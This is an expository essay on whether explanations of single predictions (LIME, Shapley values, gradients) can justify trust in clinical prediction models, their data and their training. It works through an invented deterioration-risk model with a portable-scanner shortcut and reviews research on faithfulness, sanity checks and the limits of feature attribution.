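# Can explanations of single predictions justify trust in a model, its data and its training?

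## What is being trusted: a prediction, a model, a dataset or a training process

A clinical prediction model takes measurements of a patient and returns an estimate, usually the probability that the patient has a disease or will come to some harm. Developers gather records of past patients whose outcomes are known, and a program adjusts the numbers inside the model until its estimates fit those outcomes. This adjustment is called training, the records are the training data, and each known outcome is a label. Each measurement the model uses is a feature, though medical statisticians often prefer "predictor", as does *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for appraising such models.

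A model can fit its training data closely and still fail on new patients, so developers hold back some records and test the model on them. Its accuracy on these records is called held-out accuracy. The records normally come from the same hospitals as the training data, so held-out accuracy estimates how well the model will do on other patients from those hospitals. External validation is a harder test because it tries the finished model on patients from places or periods not used in its development.

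Neither test shows why a model gives the answers it gives, and large models are too complex to understand by direct inspection. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) examined an X-ray network with 6,963,081 adjustable numbers. Explanation tools are meant to make such models easier to understand. A local explanation says why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. It is often a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to that output. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over a whole population of inputs.

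LIME, one of the best-known tools for local explanation, fits a simple model to a complicated model's behaviour around a single case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, distinguishes trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. In the paper's example of trusting a prediction, a doctor sees that a model's diagnosis of flu rests on sneezing and headache, with the absence of fatigue counting against it, and can compare those reasons with what she knows about flu. The paper calls the explanation of a single prediction "not sufficient" for trust in the whole model, and proposes showing users a varied selection of explained cases. A hospital also has an interest in whether the dataset and the training process are good, because the dataset may be used to train other models and the supplier will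 probably retrain this one.

### An example model

The differences are easier to see in a model small enough to work out by hand. This invented one estimates a patient's risk of deterioration:

risk = 0.10 + 0.20L + 0.10R + 0.50S

L is 1 if the patient has high lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen), R is 1 if the patient is breathing fast, and S is 1 if staff took the patient's X-ray on a portable scanner. Otherwise each is 0.

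The developers trained the model at hospital 1, where L and R each occur in 50% of patients and S in 4%, all independently. Staff there use portable scans only for patients who are sicker in ways that L and R do not record, so risk really is 0.50 higher when S is present. At hospital 2, 60% of patients routinely have portable scans, and the choice of scanner is unrelated to risk. Suppose that L and R are as common at hospital 2 as at hospital 1 and carry the same risk.

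| Patient | Model's estimate | True risk, hospital 1 | True risk, hospital 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of the three features | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| High lactate, fast breathing | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Portable scan only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| All three | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

At hospital 1 the model is right for every kind of patient, and a held-out test there would show no problem. At hospital 2 it predicts an average risk of 0.55, but the true average is 0.25. The portable scanner is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not reliably connected to what the developers want to detect.

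Real data can have this structure. Most of the X-rays that Zech and colleagues obtained from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Of the hospital's images, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on held-out images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Ranking the images from the first two hospitals only by which hospital they came from scored 0.861. Zech and colleagues mention that a network might learn to treat a portable scan as a sign of pneumonia, but they did not show this happening. They describe the available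 methods for finding out what drove the predictions, including heatmaps, as inexact.

### Four claims that can come apart

**This output is sound.** An estimated probability of 0.40 is sound if about 40 of 100 patients like this one would deteriorate. One patient's outcome cannot show whether the estimate is sound, because 0.40 is compatible with either outcome. The claim is false for anyone at hospital 2 who has had a portable scan. It can also be false at hospital 1, where the model is faultless, if a nurse types in the wrong lactate result.

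**This model will behave well in use.** Suppose a patient at hospital 2 has high lactate, fast breathing and an ordinary X-ray. The model estimates the risk at 0.40, which is correct. The explanation attributes +0.20 to lactate, +0.10 to breathing and 0 to the scanner, relative to a patient with none of the three features. A doctor would have good reason to accept both the estimate and the explanation, yet the model overstates the risk of 60% of the patients on the same wards by 0.50 each. Changing the weight on S from 0.50 to zero would repair the model but leave this patient's explanation exactly the same, so the explanation carries no information about the fault.

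High accuracy on held-out data is not enough to justify trust in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94.0% of held-out posts correctly, but only 57.3% of web pages about the same subjects. When they removed many features that would not carry over to other texts and retrained the classifier, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the held-out posts but rose to 69.0% on the web pages. Choosing between the two versions by held-out accuracy would therefore have favored the one that did worse on the web pages.

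*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) proves that two models can match on every test computed from their inputs, labels and outputs at the time of certification, yet decide in different ways and differ in accuracy after deployment by any chosen margin short of 50 percentage points. This could happen at hospital 1. If the patients with the unrecorded severity were exactly those who got portable scans, a model that used the severity itself would agree with the example model on every patient there. Examining how the two models decide would distinguish them, as would moving them to hospital 2. Local explanations can therefore provide information that test scores lack, provided that someone explains the prediction for the right patient.

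**This dataset represents the task.** A model can behave well even if its training data do not represent the place where it will be used. Suppose the developers at hospital 1 learn of the scanner habit and leave S out. The same records now give the model 0.12 + 0.20L + 0.10R, where the additional 0.02 is the extra risk of the portable-scan patients averaged over all patients (4% of 0.50). At hospital 2 this model overestimates each patient's risk by 0.02, which is nearly harmless. But the records still misrepresent hospital 2, and the next team to train on them with S included will reproduce the fault.

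Labels can also misrepresent the task, and a model can learn such labels perfectly. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted a report as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two institutions used.

**This training process reliably yields good models.** Suppose hospital 1 wants a model only for its own wards and trains one on a random sample of 100 of its patients. The sample is drawn fairly from the people the model will serve, but on average it contains only four patients with portable scans, and those four determine the weight on S. By chance alone, that weight typically varies by about 0.2 between such samples, so one run might give 0.50 and the next 0.30. A team can therefore get the right model by luck from an unreliable training process.

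Explanations of the finished model cannot show this, because they describe only the model that training produced. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) shows that models with equivalent predictions can disagree about which features mattered. In one worked case, two models' attributions had a correlation of 0.30. The paper advises against reporting any single model's explanation as the official reason for such a decision.

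According to Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, a belief is justified when a reliable belief-forming process produced it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) applies this view to medical AI, and Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends it to algorithms. Durán argues that the evidence of reliability comes from outside the algorithm, from sound methods, competent experts and the scrutiny of a scientific field, and that a good track record is not enough. His example is a network that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals and scored 0.954 on the same scale as the pneumonia networks. When its developers retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as a sign that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán holds that they still had no justification for believing anyone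 a criminal based on their face, and that listing the facial traits behind the score would not provide one. The example is a little too convenient for his argument. He concedes in a footnote that a defender of explanations could use them to show that the network ignored anything of scientific relevance, and that would be a good reason to reject the network.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

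So far, we have assumed that the explanation is correct. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for separating the two because an explanation can have either property without the other. For the patient at hospital 2 with all three features and an estimate of 0.90, a faithful explanation attributes 0.50 to the scanner, 0.20 to lactate and 0.10 to breathing, which a good doctor will find absurd. An explanation that attributed the whole increase to lactate and breathing would seem medically sound but would not match what the model computes.

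Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who mistakes such an explanation for the real basis of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and everyone else can only report whether it sounds right. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to improve users' decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong, which would help users do better at their task without teaching them anything true about how the model works. Since they expect perfectly faithful explanations of complex models to remain impossible, they propose grading faithfulness by degree.

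Even a faithful explanation describes only the model. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that checking a model against outcomes and an explanation against the model, however strictly, cannot show how the phenomenon itself works. In the example, "a portable scan adds 0.50" is faithful to the model at both hospitals. At hospital 1 it also matches the pattern of risk among patients, although the scanner makes nobody ill. At hospital 2 it does not match the pattern of risk. Because the explanation is the same at both hospitals, recognizing this difference requires knowledge of the hospitals themselves. Oh and Jin are writing about scientific discovery, and they accept that a good record of prediction can justify believing a model's outputs without any account of mechanism. A hospital that wants only good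 predictions can rely on such a record, as long as it comes from patients like its own.

### Warranted trust

People can trust a model strongly for the wrong reasons. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) treats trust as a belief that a model will keep to a stated contract, held by a person who stands to lose if it does not. "Be accurate for the patients of hospital 2" is one contract and "do not discriminate by race" is another, and a model can keep one and break the other. Trust is warranted when the model's actual ability to keep the contract causes it. Trust based on a polished interface is therefore unwarranted, even though it will often be correct because well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models. The user would still trust the model if someone secretly made its predictions worse.

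That suggests a test, described by Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, in which researchers measure people's trust, change how good the model is, and measure trust again. If the doctor who read the explanation of the 0.40 estimate based her confidence in the whole model on that one explanation, her confidence would be equally high whether the weight on S was 0.50 or zero, so by this definition it is unwarranted. An explanation of the estimate for a patient with a portable scan would be more useful. It would give her reason to distrust the model and also a rule for when to use it, since at hospital 2 the estimates are right for the 40% of patients with ordinary scans. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues think that trusting a model's correctness means being able to tell the cases it gets right from the cases it gets wrong.

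Felt trust is much easier to observe than warranted trust. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic who were trying out a model that suggests treatments. Seeing attributions for and against each prediction helped the psychologists to trust it, because the attributions resembled clinical reasoning. The patient records were synthetic and the study concerned perceptions, so it cannot show whether that trust was warranted. The psychologists trusted the model only for low-risk uses, such as screening before an interview, and asked for continuing evaluation data.

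Reliance, unlike trust, means acting on a model's output, whatever one feels about the model. A doctor may rely on a tool she distrusts because she has no choice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Researchers can count instances of both, which they cannot do with feelings.

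A hospital committee assessing the example model can start with a single output. It needs to know that the explanation of that output is faithful before interpreting it. It can then ask whether many explained cases together show how the model behaves, and whether direct measurements of feature importance across all patients agree. If a feature looks suspicious, the committee can examine the dataset, perhaps down to particular training examples, and then the training process. It also needs to check how clinicians act on the explanations and how the model performs on the patients it will be used for. Moons and colleagues divide the work in a similar way, with 16 questions about a model's development and 18 about its evaluation. A committee short of time could sensibly start with the model's performance, since a bad result at hospital 2 would rule the model out there however good its explanations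 looked.

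## Checking that an explanation of one prediction is right

A patient arrives at hospital 2 with high lactate, normal breathing and an ordinary X-ray (L = 1, R = 0, S = 0), and the example model estimates her risk at 0.30. If the model were a large network, a doctor would need a tool to explain this estimate and a way to check that the explanation is right. The common tools follow three approaches, which give different explanations of this patient's estimate.

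### LIME

LIME only requires the ability to run a model on new inputs, not access to its internals. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the procedure as follows.

1. Describe the case by components that are present or absent, such as the words of a text, the patches of an image or a patient's symptoms.
2. Make many altered copies of the case (5,000 in one of the paper's timings), each with a random selection of components switched off.
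3. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Choose at most K components and fit a linear model to the weighted outputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

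where f is the model under examination, z is an altered copy, z′ lists the components still present in it, and π(z) is its weight. The sum measures how badly g imitates the model near the case. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which here just rules out any g with more than K components.

Our patient has only one component to switch off, her high lactate. The model returns 0.30 for copies that keep it and 0.10 for copies without it, so LIME correctly assigns lactate +0.20. But LIME never tests a portable scan, so it provides no information about S. For a patient with all three features, it would test every combination and recover 0.20, 0.10 and 0.50. Versions of LIME that add random noise to each measurement instead of switching components off would also recover the 0.50 for our patient.

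Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits. First, the components used in the explanation may be the wrong ones. For example, no selection of image patches can explain why a model calls sepia photographs "retro". Second, if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, no linear model will approximate it well, although LIME can report how good the fit was. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) shows that a bad fit can lead LIME to credit a feature the model ignores. The model in its example computes |X₁ + X₂| and ignores a third feature, X₃. Near X₁ + X₂ = 0, where the slope changes abruptly, LIME gave X₃ a substantial share of the credit.

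### Shapley values

Game theorists use Shapley values to divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to features under the name SHAP. The idea is to start from the model's average output over some reference population, reveal the patient's features one at a time, and record how much the average moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on which features came before, so the Shapley value averages over all the orders:

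φᵢ = Σ [ |A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A) ]

The sum runs over every set A of features that excludes feature i, and n is the number of features. v(A) is the average output when the features in A have the patient's values and the rest vary as they do in the reference population. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the n features in which exactly those in A come before i.

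With the patients of hospital 1 as the reference, the average prediction is 0.27. Revealing that our patient has high lactate raises it to 0.37, normal breathing then lowers it to 0.32, and the ordinary X-ray lowers it to 0.30. The example model only adds its terms together, so each feature changes the prediction by the same amount whatever order we reveal them in. The Shapley values are therefore +0.10 for lactate, −0.05 for breathing and −0.02 for the scanner. Adding them to 0.27 gives the model's prediction for this patient, 0.30.

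The arithmetic is right and the explanation is faithful, but it doesn't show what S does. The scanner's number is the smallest of the three, so a doctor would probably overlook it.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions add up to the prediction. A missing feature gets an attribution of zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its attribution does not fall. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee all three. The proof makes Shapley values the natural choice for anyone who wants these properties, but the properties do not ensure that the values tell a doctor how a portable scan would change the estimate. Because n features have 2ⁿ subsets, software estimates the values from a sample of subsets. One estimator, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's regression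 with different weights.

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes slightly. Modern networks are built so that a computer can calculate it quickly. In the example model, the gradient is 0.20 for lactate, 0.10 for breathing and 0.50 for the scanner for every patient, so here the crudest method is the one that exposes the shortcut.

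The gradient fails as an explanation where the model's output flattens out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its input rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0. Similarly, a risk model that stopped responding to lactate above some level would give lactate a gradient of zero in the sickest patients.

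Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x, collecting gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice the computer takes 20 to 300 steps along the line. The attributions add up to the difference between the outputs at x and x′. If the baseline is a patient with none of the three features, our patient's lactate gets +0.20 and the other two features get zero.

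Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can differ even with the same baseline. Suppose a model returns the smaller of its two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients credits the first input with the entire output, because the first input is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input half, because they average over both orders of changing the inputs from their baseline values, and the output rises only when the second change is made. Sundararajan and colleagues object that Shapley values take far more computing on a deep network and require running it on mixtures of input and baseline that may be very unlike its training data, but they call the choice between these two answers "somewhat subjective".

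### Compared with whom?

| Method | Lactate | Breathing | Scanner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME, switching features off | +0.20 | not tried | not tried |
| Shapley values, reference hospital 1 | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Shapley values, reference hospital 2 | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| Gradient | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline with no features | +0.20 | 0 | 0 |

Every row describes the same patient and the same model, and no row contains a mistake. The two Shapley rows differ only in the reference population. At hospital 2 the average prediction is 0.55 because 60% of patients have portable scans, so not having one moves our patient far below the average. If a committee at hospital 2 accepted the supplier's explanations, which were computed against hospital 1, it would see −0.02 for the scanner. If it recomputed them against its own patients, it would see −0.30,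 the largest number in the row, and would presumably want to know why the scanner matters so much.

Gajewski and colleagues produced a starker case with three invented groups of patients. In one version, all the groups followed the same rule, Y = X₁ + 0.2X₂. In the other, group C followed a different rule, but a patient in the middle of group A stayed in exactly the same position. Her SHAP value for X₂ nevertheless went from positive to negative. This happened even when they applied SHAP directly to the rules instead of to a trained network, so training error was not the cause. LIME's explanation hardly changed. Gajewski and colleagues call this a flaw in SHAP, but it would be fairer to say that SHAP measures a patient's distance from an average that includes group C. The value misleads readers who take it, as is natural, to describe how the model behaves around that patient.

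When features are correlated, it also matters how the software hides a feature. It can draw the feature's values from the whole reference population or only from patients who resemble this one in the features already revealed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two options give the same Shapley values only if the features are independent, as they are in the example. Otherwise the second option can credit a feature that the model never uses. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution depends on assumptions, and that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. They want the assumptions stated with every published attribution. The first assumption for a hospital to ask about is the choice of reference population.

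### Randomizing the model

If an explanation stays the same after someone breaks the model, it was not describing the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea to test heatmaps, which color the parts of an image that mattered to a network. They replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downward, and compared the heatmaps before and after. The heatmaps changed for plain gradients and for Grad-CAM, a method that works from the network's last image-processing layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same heatmap however many layers they had randomized.

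Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. Such a map can look convincing on an X-ray because it traces the anatomy, but it would also trace the anatomy if the network were untrained. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorize, and checked whether its heatmaps differed from those of a properly trained network. Integrated Gradients had a mixed result in the first test. The outline of a bird remained visible in its maps after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values broke up almost immediately.

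Later work made the test harder to interpret. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove that random noise does very well on it, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. They also argue that a good map should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomized. If the intact lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map leaves the lake blank before and after randomization. When they instead covered parts of each image and measured how the output changed, Guided Backpropagation did clearly better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result also depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images were designed so that only one of the objects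 determined the label.

Researchers still run the randomization check, now usually as one test among several. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a network that detects crop disease. With the final classifier and the last block of layers randomized, heatmaps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, still had a correlation of 0.81 with the originals, compared with 0.37 for Grad-CAM. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails. But the two methods differed little when the whole network was randomized (0.26 and 0.18), and Binder and colleagues' argument about intact lower layers could explain some of the earlier gap. The result can also depend on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical images, one type of map looks like a clear failure on one measure, with a similarity of 0.963 to its original after full randomization, but the most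 highlighted tenth of the image overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes using a randomized network as a control. The title refers to a 2009 study that showed a dead salmon photographs of people in a brain scanner and, using the standard analysis of the time, found brain activity apparently related to the people's emotions. The paper reproduces this effect in a language model with random weights, where an analysis without statistical correction found parts of the network that apparently tracked whether a film review was positive. A standard correction removes that result. In harder cases, an effect is well above chance but no larger than in a random network, which can only be discovered by using the control.

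Passing the check is weak evidence that an explanation is right. The example model's Shapley values pass easily, because different weights would give different values, yet they still assign −0.02 to the scanner.

### Repeated runs and second opinions

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same patient can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues describe it as "fairly robust to sampling noise", but *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, warns that small changes in the sampling can change a patient's explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found this variation 2.5 to 4.6 times as large for LIME as for SHAP. But SHAP's explanations changed 3.0 to 14.1 times as much as LIME's when the researchers recoded a patient's age into bands, though part of that difference may come from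 how the two methods define an attribution.

An explanation that changes from run to run is no basis for a decision, so repeating the run is worth the few seconds it takes. But a steady result proves little, because an explanation that never changes, whatever the input, is the most stable one possible, as Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) note in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*.

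Many practitioners compare explanation methods, but they report that the methods often disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. By disagreement, they meant that the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. Almost all of them thought the raw numbers were not comparable between methods. The researchers also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of their answers, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or said they didn't know how to decide.

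Recent medical studies report everything from near-total disagreement to complete agreement:

- *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy falls when one feature is shuffled across patients. The highest rank correlation between any two was 0.11.
- *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* found that SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five features, depending on the model and the stage of disease.
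- *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* found the same top three features with both methods, and took this as strong evidence that they are the core predictors.

The diabetes result is less alarming than it looks, because permutation importance measures how features affect accuracy over a whole population and need not match explanations of single predictions. Agreement like that in the heart failure result is less reassuring than it seems, since two methods can share a blind spot, or the model can be so simple that they could hardly differ. *Interpretable multimodal machine learning for injury risk stratification in adolescent athletes* notes that some of the agreement it found between SHAP and LIME follows from how the methods work on a linear model. In the example model, Shapley values with hospital 1 as the reference, LIME and Integrated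 Gradients share a blind spot. All three rank lactate first for our patient and attribute almost nothing to the scanner. Only the fourth method, which disagrees with them, would have alerted the committee.

A disagreement between methods also doesn't show which one is wrong. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compared three gradient-based methods on networks that plan delivery routes. The methods emphasized different kinds of features, but they scored within two percentage points of each other when tested by disturbing the stop each rated most important, which changed the network's decision about half the time. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), however, ranked methods by rebuilding each model from its explanations and measuring how closely the copy matched. SHAP came first and LIME last, 0.26 apart in R², the share of variation reproduced. Refitting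 the coefficients changed LIME's score by more than 0.2 and SHAP's by only 0.025, which suggests that much of LIME's deficit was due to scale.

### What a zero can hide

One team used Shapley values to study who should be eligible for cancer trials, and concluded that criteria with values near zero had no effect on the trial's result. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, quote this as an example of an inference that is not valid in general. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

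- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the model's output for this case minus its average output over the reference population.
- **Linearity:** if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an explanation as a hypothesis test. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a model's output would change if a patient's age were a few years higher or lower. The null hypothesis is that the output would stay the same, and the alternative is that it would change by some stated amount. The doctor sees only the attributions and uses some rule to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. The rule's specificity is the chance of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity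 is the chance of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Each is the worst case over all models for which the relevant hypothesis holds. Guessing without the attributions gives a specificity and a sensitivity that add up to 1, such as 0.5 each for a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can exceed that sum.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take values on both sides of the patient's own, and part of the reference population must lie outside the range in question. Second, the set of possible models must include models that behave in any way we choose inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

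A model that uses only age shows why the theorem holds. Suppose it gives a 60-year-old a risk of 0.30. By completeness, the attribution for age is 0.30 minus the model's average over the reference population. If the model returns 0.30 at every age, its average is also 0.30 and age gets an attribution of zero. Another model might rise steeply between 55 and 65 but still average 0.30 because of its values at other ages. Age again gets zero, even though being a year older would change the estimate. A third model might return 0.30 between 55 and 65 and 0.10 at all other ages. Age then gets a positive attribution, even though a few years either way would make no difference. Changing the model's output at ages far from the patient's can therefore move the attribution to any value without changing the output at nearby ages.

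The theorem does not apply to linear models, which are not rich enough because a straight line cannot bend. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average. Someone who knew that the example model was linear and that 4% of the reference patients had portable scans could divide the Shapley value of −0.02 by −0.04 to recover the weight of 0.50. This does not work for age if the patient is of exactly average age, because the Shapley value for age is then zero whatever its weight.

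Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that attributions can mislead even when a model is not the worst case. They prove that, for a very simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time on average. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images.

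Bilodeau and colleagues rule out using a comparison with an average to forecast what happens when one feature changes. They also prove that the plain gradient can answer the question about sensitivity perfectly if the change is small enough. Sarpong and Commey summarize the theorem too broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

### Changing one feature and running the model again

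Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on enough altered inputs to find out. For our patient, we want to know how a portable scan would change her estimate. Setting S to 1 and leaving every other input unchanged raises it from 0.30 to 0.80. This takes one extra run of the model and reveals an effect that LIME, the Shapley values from hospital 1 and Integrated Gradients all missed.

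For a feature that can take many values, they analyze a test that tries n random values within the range and raises the alarm if any of them changes the output by more than ε. The test never gives a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(cδ))ⁿ

where δ is the size of the range and c is the fastest rate at which the output can change. To detect a change of 1% in the output within a 5% change in the feature, with c = 1, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The cost rises steeply if features may have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 runs.

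Direct queries also provide a way of marking an explanation. Yeh and colleagues define its infidelity as the average squared gap between the change in output that the explanation predicts and the change that occurs:

infidelity = E[ (I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Here, I is a random change to the input and φ is the explanation. The gradient of the example model scores zero, which is the best possible score. But the score depends on which changes the examiner includes. If none of them changes the scanner, an explanation that gives S a weight of zero scores just as well.

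Sundararajan and colleagues warn that an altered image may be unlike anything in the network's training data, so the output may drop because the image is strange and not because the missing part was important. Switching the scanner type avoids this problem, because plenty of patients with high lactate have portable scans, but blanking out half a lung does not. The hospital should also run the queries itself where it can, since a provider can produce explanations that make the model look better than it is.

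A query tests the model on only one patient. Suppose the model added the 0.50 only for patients who had a portable scan and were also breathing fast. Setting S to 1 would then leave our patient at 0.30, and the committee would have to try the same change on another patient to find the fault.

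## Drawing conclusions about a model from many single explanations

A committee that can explain one prediction can explain thousands, but it then has to judge the model from those explanations. It can read a few selected cases, average the numbers across explanations, or sort the explanations into groups. Any of these methods can reveal or hide the scanner's influence in the example model.

### Choosing a few cases to read

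Ribeiro and colleagues assume that a person has the patience to read some number B of explanations, and ask which B to show. Their method, submodular pick, first explains every case in a dataset and enters the results in a table, the explanation matrix W. Each row is a case and each column is a feature. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the size of feature j's weight in the explanation of case i, ignoring its sign. A feature's importance is the square root of its column total:

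Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

A set of cases covers a feature if the explanation of at least one case gives that feature a nonzero weight. The coverage of the set is the total importance of the features it covers, so a second case with the same features as the first adds no coverage.

Finding the B cases with the greatest coverage is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance quickly. Submodular pick therefore builds the set one case at a time, always adding the case that increases coverage most. Coverage is "submodular", meaning that a case never adds more coverage to a set than it would add to a smaller part of that set. This greedy method therefore always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the greatest possible coverage.

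Suppose the committee applies this to 100 typical patients from hospital 1, and LIME explains each estimate by switching features off. Fifty patients have a lactate weight of 0.20, fifty have a breathing weight of 0.10 and four have a scanner weight of 0.50. The column totals are 10, 5 and 2, and the importances are 3.16, 2.24 and 1.41. About one patient in 100 has all three features, and submodular pick would choose that patient first. If there is no such patient, it would first choose someone with high lactate and fast breathing, then someone with a portable scan. Two explanations are therefore enough to expose the shortcut, while two patients chosen at random would include a portable scan only 8% of the time.

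This works only because LIME leaves out the features a patient lacks. With Shapley values, even a patient with an ordinary X-ray gets a nonzero value for the scanner, −0.02. Every patient then covers every feature, and the method gives no basis for choosing one patient over another.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested submodular pick by simulating users who had to choose between two classifiers of product reviews. They added ten artificial features to the data. In the training and validation data, each appeared in 10% of reviews in one class and 20% in the other, so using them could help a classifier. In the test data, each appeared in 10% of reviews in both classes and was useless. They trained pairs of classifiers until they had a pair whose validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1% and test accuracy by at least 5%. The simulated user read B explanations from each classifier, distrusted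 any artificial feature that appeared in them, and chose the classifier with fewer predictions that depended on distrusted features. Across 800 runs, the simulated user chose the better classifier more often with LIME and submodular pick than with the alternatives. The advantage over LIME with random cases was largest when B was small.

The simulated user recognises every artificial feature on sight, but we can't expect the same of a doctor who sees "portable scanner" in a list of clinical variables. Real people also did well, though, when Ribeiro and colleagues showed internet workers six explained posts from each of the two atheism and Christianity classifiers, with 100 people in each version of the experiment. The workers were good at picking the classifier that did better on web pages even when the posts were random, and clearly better when submodular pick had selected them.

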